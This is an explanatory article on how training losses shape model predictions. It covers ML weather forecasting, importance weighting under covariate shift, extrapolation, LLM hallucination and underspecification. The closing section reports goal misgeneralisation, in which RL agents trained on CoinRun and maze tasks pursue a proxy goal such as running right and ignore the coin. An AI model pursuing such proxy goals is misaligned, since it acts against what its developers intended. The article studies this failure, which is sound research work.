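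The projection formula gives a similar result for errors in recorded costs. If a faulty clock adds the same half hour to the recorded times of both routes, the gradient of regret doesn't change, whereas a model trained on squared error would learn to predict half an hour too much for each. If the clock affects only one route, the error enters the gradient, and the projection magnifies it in directions where the cost is nearly flat. Lee and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when they added noise and altered the constraints.

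## Weather forecasts trained on squared error

Unlike a depot, which has one cost function, a weather service has users with many different ones, so it can't train its forecasts on each user's decisions. The first successful machine-learned weather models were instead trained to minimize mean squared error. For forecasts up to ten days ahead, these models match or beat the leading physics-based systems on many standard measures, but their maps grow smoother the further ahead they forecast.

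GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, is typical. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two recent times and predicts the state six hours later. The output is about 86 million numbers, covering temperature, wind, humidity and other variables on a quarter-degree grid. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast runs forty times, mostly on its own earlier output. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows a GraphCast forecast made three and a half days before Eunice, a winter storm of February 2022. The forecast includes the storm, but it is too weak and too smooth.

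### The double penalty

Suppose a storm raises the wind by 30 metres per second in one grid cell, and the forecast puts it one cell too far east. The squared error is 900 in the cell where the forecast missed the storm and another 900 in the cell where it wrongly predicted one, or 1,800 altogether. A forecast with no storm has an error of only 900. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It was already a problem before machine learning, because a physics-based model with a finer grid produces more small features that can be out of place.

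When squared error is the training loss, the double penalty changes the forecast itself. Suppose the storm is equally likely to be in any of four cells. Putting it in one of them gives an expected error of 1,350, and leaving it out gives 900. Predicting an extra 7.5 metres per second in all four cells gives the lowest possible expected error, 675, because 7.5 is the mean for each cell. With ten possible cells, the best prediction is an extra 3 metres per second in each. As the lead time increases, the storm could be in more places, so the best forecast becomes flatter.

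Small features suffer most. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, calculate the error for a wave pattern of amplitude $A$ and wavelength $\lambda$ that the forecast displaces by a distance $d$. The mean squared error is

$$A^2\left[1-\cos(2\pi d/\lambda)\right].$$

For a weather pattern shaped like a sine wave of amplitude $A$, a flat forecast, which predicts the average everywhere, has a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. It scores better than a forecast of the same wave in the wrong place once the displacement exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, which is about 33 km for a 200 km wavelength and 1,300 km for an 8,000 km wavelength.

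### How much the forecast shrinks

Subich and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a single quantity. Let the true value $Y$ have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the forecast $X$ have mean 0, standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$ with the truth. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=s^2+1-2rs=(s-r)^2+1-r^2.$$

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes $s$ but not $r$. A model that can't raise its correlation can therefore still lower its error by shrinking its forecasts until $s=r$, where the error is $1-r^2$.

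If $r=0.5$, a forecast with realistic amplitude ($s=1$) has an error of 1.0, while the same forecast at half the amplitude is less realistic but has a lower error of 0.75. Predicting zero every day also gives an error of 1.0, so by this measure the realistic forecast is no better than one that contains no information.

This blurring complicates comparisons between machine-learned and physics-based models. A physics-based model simulates the motion of the air and keeps its storms at roughly full strength. A network whose forecasts have the same correlation with the actual weather but a smaller amplitude has a lower squared error, even though its forecasts contain no more information about the weather. GraphCast's developers therefore also made comparisons that allowed for optimal blurring, and Subich and colleagues report that GraphCast's advantage was not just a result of blurring.

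### Smoothing at different scales

A weather map can be split into patterns of different wavelengths, much as a sound can be split into frequencies. The squared error of the map is the sum of the errors at each wavelength, so the derivation applies to each wavelength separately. The correlation at each wavelength is called the coherence. It falls with lead time, fastest at short wavelengths.

Garg and colleagues prove that the best squared-error forecast has less variance than the real weather, and that the shortfall equals the variance that can't be predicted from the starting conditions. They also ran ten machine-learned models, seven of them trained on squared error, from 30 starting dates. After one day, the seven models' forecasts had nearly the right variance at most wavelengths. They had less than half the right variance at wavelengths of about 500 km by day 5, and at about 1,300 km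 by day 15. The seven included graph networks, transformers and models built on spherical waves, so architecture is unlikely to explain the missing variance. The three models trained on other losses kept their small-scale variance.

Each of the ten models also had its own training data and schedule, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Subich and colleagues come closer by changing the loss of a single model.

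### Separating amplitude from position

For wavelength band $k$, let $a_k$ be the amplitude in the forecast, $b_k$ the amplitude in the real weather and $r_k$ the coherence. Squared error can be written as

$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2a_kb_k(1-r_k).$$

The first term is the error in amplitude. The second is the penalty for patterns that don't line up with the real ones. It is proportional to the forecast's amplitude, so a model can reduce it by flattening the forecast. Subich and colleagues remove this incentive by replacing $a_kb_k$ with the larger of $a_k^2$ and $b_k^2$:

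$$\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2+2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)(1-r_k).$$

With a true amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.5, a forecast with full amplitude now has a loss of 1.0, and one with half the amplitude has a loss of 1.25. Like squared error, the loss is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no extra parameters to tune.

Subich and colleagues took the published GraphCast model and trained it further on this loss. This used about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while training a model of this size from scratch takes about a year on similar hardware. They tested the retrained model on weather from 2022, which was not in the training data.

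They report that the effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which the forecasts are realistic, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The improvement is large, but the two figures use different criteria, so their ratio doesn't show that the resolution became eight times finer. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost 25% of their variance. The new model lost only a little variance at middle wavelengths, so its result under that criterion would have depended heavily on the exact cutoff. The 160 km figure is the wavelength at which the new model's long forecasts begin to have too much variance instead of too little.

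Forecasts of tropical cyclone strength also improved. The original model made cyclones too weak, and this bias grew with lead time. In the new model, they were about as strong as in the analysis, the estimate of the real atmosphere used as the training target. The analysis itself makes cyclones somewhat too weak compared with observations. Errors in the cyclones' positions didn't change. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and the original model already predicted these winds well.

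Extra training doesn't explain the sharper forecasts. Subich and colleagues ran the same training schedule with squared error and with absolute error, and both models' forecasts remained too smooth. The new loss is less suited to rain, which is patchy and never negative, so its waves don't behave as the derivation assumes. Ensembles from the new model were worse than the original's at forecasting rain at short lead times.

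### Training an ensemble

A sharp forecast still shows the storm in only one place, without indicating how likely that is. Weather services estimate the likelihood by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a storm in a city, the estimated chance is 20%.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the quality of an ensemble. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, it is

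$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}|x_i-x_k|,$$

where each sum runs over all $M$ members. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, and lower scores are better. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule for the forecast distribution.

Suppose the temperature tomorrow will be 10 or 20 degrees, with equal probability, depending on when a front arrives. If every member predicts 15, the average distance to the outcome is 5 and the average distance between members is zero, so the score is 5. If half the members predict 10 and half predict 20, the average distance to the outcome is still 5, but the members are now 5 degrees apart on average. Half of that is subtracted, so the score improves to 2.5. Too much spread makes the score worse. If half the members predict 5 and half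 predict 25, both averages rise to 10 and the score is 5 again.

Sharper forecasts don't always have a better CRPS. Subich and colleagues made ensembles from GraphCast forecasts started 12 hours apart. At five days, the model trained further on their loss did best for temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. For wind at that height, it scored 1.341 (lower is better), almost the same as the original model's 1.340, while the blurrier model trained on absolute error scored 1.313.

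Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, used the CRPS as a training loss. They work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics-based model, the IFS, and a machine-learned one, the AIFS. Their model adds new random noise inside the network for each ensemble member. With this loss, the network learns to turn the noise into differences between forecasts that reflect the real uncertainty.

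Lang and colleagues trained with only two or four members to save computation. The double sum in the formula includes each member's distance to itself, which is always zero, so a small ensemble appears less spread out than it is. Training would then favour forecasts with too little spread. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$. But if every member except one equals the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the fair score. They therefore used a weighted average of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS.

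The AIFS trained on squared error lost small-scale detail as the lead time increased, but the members of AIFS-CRPS still had realistic detail after ten days. Lang and colleagues also compared AIFS-CRPS with the IFS ensemble over eight months of 2024, with 50 members in each. AIFS-CRPS had a coarser grid, with a spacing of about 30 km compared with 9 km for the IFS, but it scored 5 to 20% better on most variables above the surface and also scored better on most surface variables.

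The model did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in the loss, and its rain forecasts fell behind after about eight days. Outside the tropics, the spread of its forecasts was too large for some variables. Lang and colleagues think this is because they used starting conditions whose differences had been tuned for the IFS.

### Diffusion models and forecasts in use

Diffusion models produce ensembles in another way. During training, developers add noise to data on the real future weather, and the network learns to recover the original data from the noisy version and the current weather. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Each member of the ensemble starts from different noise, so the forecasts differ.

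The network that removes the noise is usually trained on squared error, which produces blurred forecasts when a model must predict the future in a single step. Here the forecasts are sharp because the network predicts, at each stage, the mean of only the weather states consistent with the partly cleaned map. As the noise disappears, fewer states fit, and the map approaches one of them.

It isn't clear whether CRPS training or diffusion is better overall. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, two CRPS-trained ensembles had close to the right variance at day 5, while Atlas, a diffusion-type model from NVIDIA, had too much at short wavelengths. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that U-Cast, a fairly simple network tuned on the CRPS, matched the diffusion model GenCast on a coarse grid. These models differ in more than their losses, so the results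 don't isolate the effect of the loss. CRPS training has a clear advantage in forecasting speed, because AIFS-CRPS runs its network once for each six-hour step and a diffusion model runs its network several times.

Adamov and colleagues also tried to produce ensembles without retraining, by adding random noise to the parameters of four models that normally make single forecasts. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast based only on past climate and 1 for a perfect forecast. At ten days, their ensembles scored between 0.04 and 0.13 below the best model trained to produce ensembles.

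Weather services now use machine-learned ensembles in daily forecasting. AIFS-ENS, the operational successor to AIFS-CRPS, is ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental version that uses the same approach to forecast up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of the IFS ensemble from the second week onward. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a machine-learned single forecast, a machine-learned ensemble, and a hybrid with its older ensemble. According to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, NOAA is still working on the systems' hurricane forecasts and on the range of outcomes in the ensemble.

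Physics-based models are still in use. In *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), the Hungarian news site Qubit reported upgrades to the IFS and the AIFS, including better IFS forecasts of heavy showers. Machine-learned systems also depend on the older methods for their starting conditions, as ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* explains.

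### What a point-by-point score misses

AIFS-CRPS calculates its loss separately for each variable at each grid point and then takes a weighted average. A forecast can have the right distribution at every point and still have the wrong relationships between points.

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability, and none on the other. In a good ensemble, half the members put the rain on the first town and half on the second. In a bad one, half the members have rain in both towns and half have none in either. Each town has a 50% chance of rain in both ensembles, so the point-by-point CRPS is the same. But a river that drains both towns is certain to receive a total of 10 mm. Every member of the good ensemble predicts that total, while members of the bad one predict 0 or 20 mm. The CRPS of the total is therefore 0 for the good ensemble and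 5 mm for the bad one.

Adamov and colleagues found a similar case in real forecasts. They added noise to one model in two ways, and the resulting ensembles had equal CRPS skill at ten days. The spread of the average over the whole map was about 1.8 times what it should have been in the first ensemble and about 0.8 times in the second. The noise in the first ensemble raised or lowered values across the whole map, which the CRPS did not reflect because it is computed point by point.

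Training over several forecast steps probably helps, because a wrong combination of wind and pressure leads to wrong local forecasts later. Lang and colleagues trained on forecasts up to three days long, but an early version of their model still developed spurious small-scale patterns, and the contours on its pressure maps became wiggly. They fixed this by changing the network so that it no longer carried fine detail directly from one step to the next. Another option is to change the loss, as FourCastNet 3 does by adding a CRPS calculated on wave patterns, each of which depends on many grid points.

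### When the smooth forecast is the right one

Some users need the mean forecast that training on squared error produces. If gas demand rises by a fixed amount for each degree the temperature falls, a supplier can calculate expected demand from the mean temperature alone, and sharpening the forecast would only add error. The smoothing also has little effect on some variables. Temperature near the ground depends strongly on elevation, which the model receives as input, and Subich and colleagues found that the original GraphCast already produced realistic temperature extremes.

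A wind farm needs more than the mean wind speed to predict its output, because power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until a turbine reaches its maximum output. If the wind is equally likely to be 4 or 8 metres per second, the mean is 6, and the power at 6 is a quarter less than the average of the power at 4 and at 8. A farmer deciding whether to protect a crop needs the probability of frost, which the mean temperature doesn't give. An ensemble can serve all of these users, because the supplier can average its members, the wind farm can calculate the power for each member, and the farmer can count how many members predict frost.

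A single sharp forecast is useful for showing what a storm might look like and as input to other models that need realistic small-scale weather. It is a poor basis for deciding which town to evacuate, because its sharpness does not indicate how uncertain the storm's position is.

### Extremes beyond the training record

A model can underestimate an extreme event because of its loss or because its training data contain nothing as extreme. Subich and colleagues found evidence that the loss contributes. When they changed it, keeping the schedule and data fixed in their control runs, the forecast cyclones became stronger. But they didn't select cyclones stronger than any in the training data, and they caution that they haven't shown how the model behaves in conditions unlike its training data.

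Garg and colleagues examine the data and derive a bound under which every data-driven model underestimates record-breaking extremes, by an amount proportional to how far the event exceeds the record. They tested this on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the 2023 European heatwave, the 2021 Texas freeze and Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. The forecasts were not extreme enough, and the shortfall grew roughly linearly with the event's severity, though it differed between hot and cold events.

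However, a shortfall proportional to the outcome can occur even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with $r=0.5$, the forecast with realistic amplitude averages 2 on days when the true value was 4, and 3 on days when it was 6. The forecast that minimises squared error averages 1 and 1.5 on those days. Both fall short because days with extreme outcomes are mostly days when the unpredictable part of the weather pushed the value towards that extreme. The choice of loss accounts for the gap between the two forecasts, and missing data could add a further shortfall.

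Garg and colleagues did not include a physics-based model. One would have been a useful comparison, since it faces the same unpredictability but doesn't need past examples of record heat. The four events also may not all have been new to every model they tested. For example, Lang and colleagues trained the original AIFS-CRPS partly on analyses from 2016 to 2023, a period that includes all four.

A cleaner test would remove the strongest storms from the training data, retrain the model with the same loss, and compare its forecasts of those storms with the forecasts of a model trained on all the data. The storms would be equally unpredictable for both models and the loss would be the same, so any consistent difference would come from the data. Running the test with both squared error and the CRPS would show whether training an ensemble reduces the effect of removing the storms.

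## Inputs unlike the training data

A storm stronger than any on record is one case of distribution shift. The kind statisticians understand best is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on house prices from a whole country and then used in a district where nearly every house is large. Large houses cost the same there as elsewhere, but they make up a far larger share of the inputs than they did in training.

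Some systems cause the shift in inputs themselves. A robot's small mistakes can take it to positions that its demonstrations never covered, and optimising a learned reward can lead to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. The classical theory deals with the simpler case, where the inputs change for reasons outside the system.

### Reweighting the loss

The theory goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) that a model fitted by maximum likelihood needs no correction under covariate shift if it is well specified. If the model is misspecified, its loss should be reweighted towards the inputs it will receive in use.

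A well-specified model stays right because its true parameter $\theta^*$ is the best one at every input separately. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the short proof. At any input $x$, the expected log loss of another parameter $\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\ge 0.$$

Averaging over a different mixture of inputs changes how much each one counts, but $\theta^*$ still has the lowest total.

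A misspecified model has no parameter that is best everywhere, so the mixture of inputs matters. The correction, called importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

which compares how common the input is in use with how common it was in training.

In a simple example, the target is $y=x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the inputs in use are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The least-squares line on the training inputs is $2x-\tfrac{2}{3}$, and its mean squared error in use is 0.089. Reweighting gives training inputs above 1 a weight of 2 and those below 1 a weight of zero, so the new fit uses only the upper half of the data. The resulting line is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, and its error in use is 0.0056. A quadratic can match the target exactly, so its error is zero with or without weights.

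| Mean squared error | Inputs 0 to 2 (training) | Inputs 1 to 2 (use) | Inputs 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 0.089 | 0.089 | 4.8 |
| Reweighted line | 0.67 | 0.0056 | 1.3 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the plain line, the reweighted line has more than seven times the error on the training inputs but one-sixteenth the error in use. A developer who compared the two on held-out examples from the training distribution would therefore pick the wrong one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes correcting this by applying the same weights to the held-out examples.

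Weights also make a fit noisier. If the outcomes had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the plain line would predict better than the reweighted one with fewer than about 220 training examples, because the reweighted line uses only half of the examples. As a compromise, Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, an example with weight 100 counts only 10 times as much as one with weight 1.

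No weighting can help with inputs from 2 to 3, because there are no training examples there to weight. The quadratic still works, but noise affects it more. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that the excess loss of plain maximum likelihood in use shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

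and that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ (Fisher information) measure how strongly the parameters affect the predicted distribution on the training inputs and on the inputs in use.

For the quadratic, the trace is 3 on inputs from 1 to 2 and 61.5 on inputs from 2 to 3. With 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the expected squared error is about 0.03 on the nearer range and 0.6 on the farther one, so the model needs about 20 times as much data to be equally accurate on the farther range. Reweighting would double the error on the nearer range to 0.06, because it discards half the examples and corrects nothing. The developer also has to know that the curve stays quadratic beyond 2, and cannot confirm this with data from 0 to 2.

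### Why weights fade in large networks

A line can't fit a parabola everywhere, so the weights on the training examples determine where it fits well and where it fits poorly. This trade-off doesn't arise for a network large enough to fit every training example.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 10,000 small photographs to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on networks trained without regularisation. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because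 the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. But if a 256-fold weight still mattered, it should have produced far more disagreement than a change of random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

The shape of log loss accounts for much of this. When a network can separate the classes perfectly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its scores. Once the scores are large, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is about $e^{-m}$, and

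$$256\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-5.5)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 5 but a very small one when they are around 500. Soudry and colleagues had already proved that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the positions of the examples and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a theory of the effect of weighting in deep networks.

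*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the demonstrated failures all involve losses with this exponential tail. If a loss fell like $1/m$ instead, a weight of 256 would be equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, and its effect would not fade as the scores grew. An L2 penalty is another remedy, since it discourages large parameters and so keeps the scores from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weighting's effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the effective weight then depends on the size of the penalty, and that nobody knows what size produces a given weighting.

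These experiments weighted whole classes instead of individual inputs. They also don't show that large networks are safe under covariate shift, because a model can fit all its training examples and still be far from the true function between and beyond them. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that even kernel ridge regression, which can represent very flexible functions, converges to a function that depends on the weights if the true function is outside the model class. Extra capacity reduces the need for weights by bringing the model class closer to the true function.

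### Drifting towards a constant

When inputs resemble nothing in the training data, a common expectation is that a network's answers will be arbitrary and overconfident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose instead that the predictions drift towards one particular answer, which the training loss determines. It is the best answer a model could give without looking at the input:

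$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}(f,y_i).$$

For the drive that usually takes 10 minutes but sometimes takes 60, the best constant prediction is the mean under squared error and the probabilities of the two durations under log loss. For a model that outputs a normal distribution and trains on its likelihood, the best constant prediction has a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 minutes.

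Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as noise on photographs and blur on faces. Others were natural: sketches in place of photographs, pictures of skin lesions from patients in a different country, and product reviews by different customers. They trained the networks with log loss for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the likelihood of a normal distribution for continuous outcomes.

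To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. It scores 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and 1 if it always can. The higher this score, the closer the networks' predictions were to the best constant. This trend held for all three losses and for both image and text models. The networks that output a normal distribution also predicted larger standard deviations as the shift grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, which may have selected predictions that were already unconfident.

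Kang and colleagues trace the drift toward a constant output to how signals pass through the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which is made up of constants that don't depend on the input. Training aligns the matrices with the features that training examples produce. Suppose a layer computes $3\phi_1+0\phi_2+b$ from two features. A familiar input with features $(2,0)$ gives $6+b$, while an unfamiliar one with features $(0,2)$ gives only $b$. In the networks they examined, features from unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the weight matrices, and the signal shrank further in each later layer, so the biases dominated the output.

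In these networks, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant, although biases need not produce a sensible answer. Kang and colleagues partly explain this result for a simplified two-class network with one bias at the end. Training pushes that bias in proportion to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant.

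The drift towards a constant prediction does not occur when an unusual input strongly activates the network's features. An attacker makes adversarial images by altering ordinary ones slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. These images produced larger features than ordinary images did, and predictions farther from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages as Kang and colleagues added more impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels sharply. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

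Networks with few inputs can also continue in a straight line beyond their data, which *Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts with the drift toward a constant. A network of rectified linear units, which pass positive values and output zero for negative ones, computes a function made of straight pieces. One that fits $y=x^2$ on inputs from 0 to 2 might leave that range with a slope of about 4 and so predict 36 at $x=10$. The true value is 100, and the best constant for the training range is 1.33. *Exactness at Inference* suggests that the constant can be the more dangerous error, because a plausible middling number attracts less suspicion than a wild one.

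### When the constant is to abstain

If predictions drift towards a known answer, a developer can try to make that answer cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where a system either names the class of an image or abstains. A correct class earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. They trained a network on squared error to predict each action's reward, and the system took the action with the highest predicted reward.

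With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

and the reward for abstaining is always 0. A network that has drifted all the way to the constant therefore abstains. As Kang and colleagues added noise to photographs of cars, the system abstained more and more often, although the training data never labelled an image as too strange to classify.

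On unfamiliar inputs, a classifier trained on log loss drifts towards a probability of 0.1 for each class. It then picks the class with the slightly higher probability, and if it is right one time in ten, it averages $-3.5$ points. Across four datasets, the classifier and the reward predictor earned similar rewards on ordinary images, but the reward predictor increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less like the training data.

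The classifier's loss is only part of the problem. The system could use the classifier's probabilities to decide when to abstain. Naming a class is worthwhile only if its probability $p$ satisfies $p-4(1-p)>0$, or $p>0.8$, so a system that applied this rule to probabilities of 0.1 would abstain too. Kang and colleagues used a version of this rule as a benchmark, with probabilities recalibrated on the shifted images. The reward predictor came fairly close to the benchmark's performance without needing such images.

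Whether the network answers cautiously also depends on the mix of training examples. Under the same scoring scheme, if 95% of the images had shown healthy tissue, always answering "healthy" would have earned an average reward of $0.95-0.2=0.75$. A network drifting towards its constant output would then label every unfamiliar scan healthy.

### Unfamiliar questions for language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a related idea on Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. Developers usually train such a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, some of which concern things the model knows little about. The model can't work out the right answers to these from what it already knows, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like.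 They hypothesized that the model gives its best guess based on these typical answers whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

The experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The team judged how familiar a question was by how well the model answered it before fine-tuning. In one MMLU experiment, the answers A to D were equally common among familiar training questions, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. An average over all the training questions would have kept some probability on A and D, so the even split reflects only the unfamiliar examples.

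On TriviaQA, the team changed the training answer to "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. In a control run, they used the same number of "I don't know" answers but did not tie them to unfamiliar questions, and the model's tendency to give that answer no longer depended on how familiar the question was. Results were similar with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers instead of supplying them. Those models guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions depending on which scored better on average for such questions in training.

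### Equal loss, different behaviour

A network that drifts to a constant at least fails predictably. In many other cases, the training loss doesn't determine what a model will do on inputs unlike its training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial, the first five terms of its Taylor series. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two differ by less than 0.01, so with a little noise in the data, no test on that range could show which one is right. At $3\pi$ the sine is zero and the polynomial is close to 800. Giving a network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs solves the problem, but only because the developer already knows the function repeats.

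*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In a minimal example, two features are always equal in training, $x_1=x_2$, and the outcome equals both. If the model predicts $ax_1+bx_2$, every pair with $a+b=1$ has zero loss. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so the difference between them does not change during training. A run that starts at $a=0.3$ and $b=-0.1$ ends at $a=0.7$ and $b=0.3$, and a run that starts at $a=-0.2$ and $b=0.4$ ends at $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$. For an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first model predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.2.

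D'Amour and colleagues tested models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained copies of each model that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them on inputs such as altered images or data from particular groups of patients. In every application, copies that did equally well on held-out data varied in their performance on the stress tests. Byrd and Lipton's networks for telling cats from dogs showed a similar pattern. On average, 78% of the runs agreed on a test image, but only 71% agreed on an image of something other than a cat or a dog.

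Underspecification differs from a case in which relying on the wrong feature gives the lowest training loss. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model of the training data had to use it, and every copy would share the fault. Training several copies and comparing them on shifted data can reveal underspecification. Agreement between the copies doesn't show that they are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

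### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a shortcut of this sort in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

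An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage might come only from getting killed or stuck less often. Without the baseline, a 59% success rate could easily look like partial learning of the right goal.

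More varied training data largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there even when the cheese's position varied over a region around it, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

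The two-feature model suggests why training consistently produces the same shortcut. If $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$ in training and both coefficients start at zero, gradient descent moves $b$ three times as fast as $a$. As a result, $x_2$ accounts for 90% of the prediction, although $x_1$ alone would have been enough. "Run right" may have a similar advantage over "find the coin", since it applies at every step and doesn't require the agent to recognise anything.

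It is hard to predict which features will have this advantage. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams trained their agents on images of similar games, and small differences in how the objects looked may have been enough to reverse the preference.

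In their much larger study, Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them on one object and then on another, and watched each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that were new to it. A single score per object, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted for 89.73% of the remaining pairs which object an agent would choose more often, even though nothing in the training rewarded consistency between objects that had never appeared together.

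Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after a second stage of training that didn't involve those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. The two-feature model does the same. If $b$ is already 1 after the first stage, the loss in the second stage is zero and $a$ never changes. Brown and Young could predict much of the agents' behaviour from their training history with a small model of this kind, though only for simple mazes with a known list of features.

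### Outer and inner alignment

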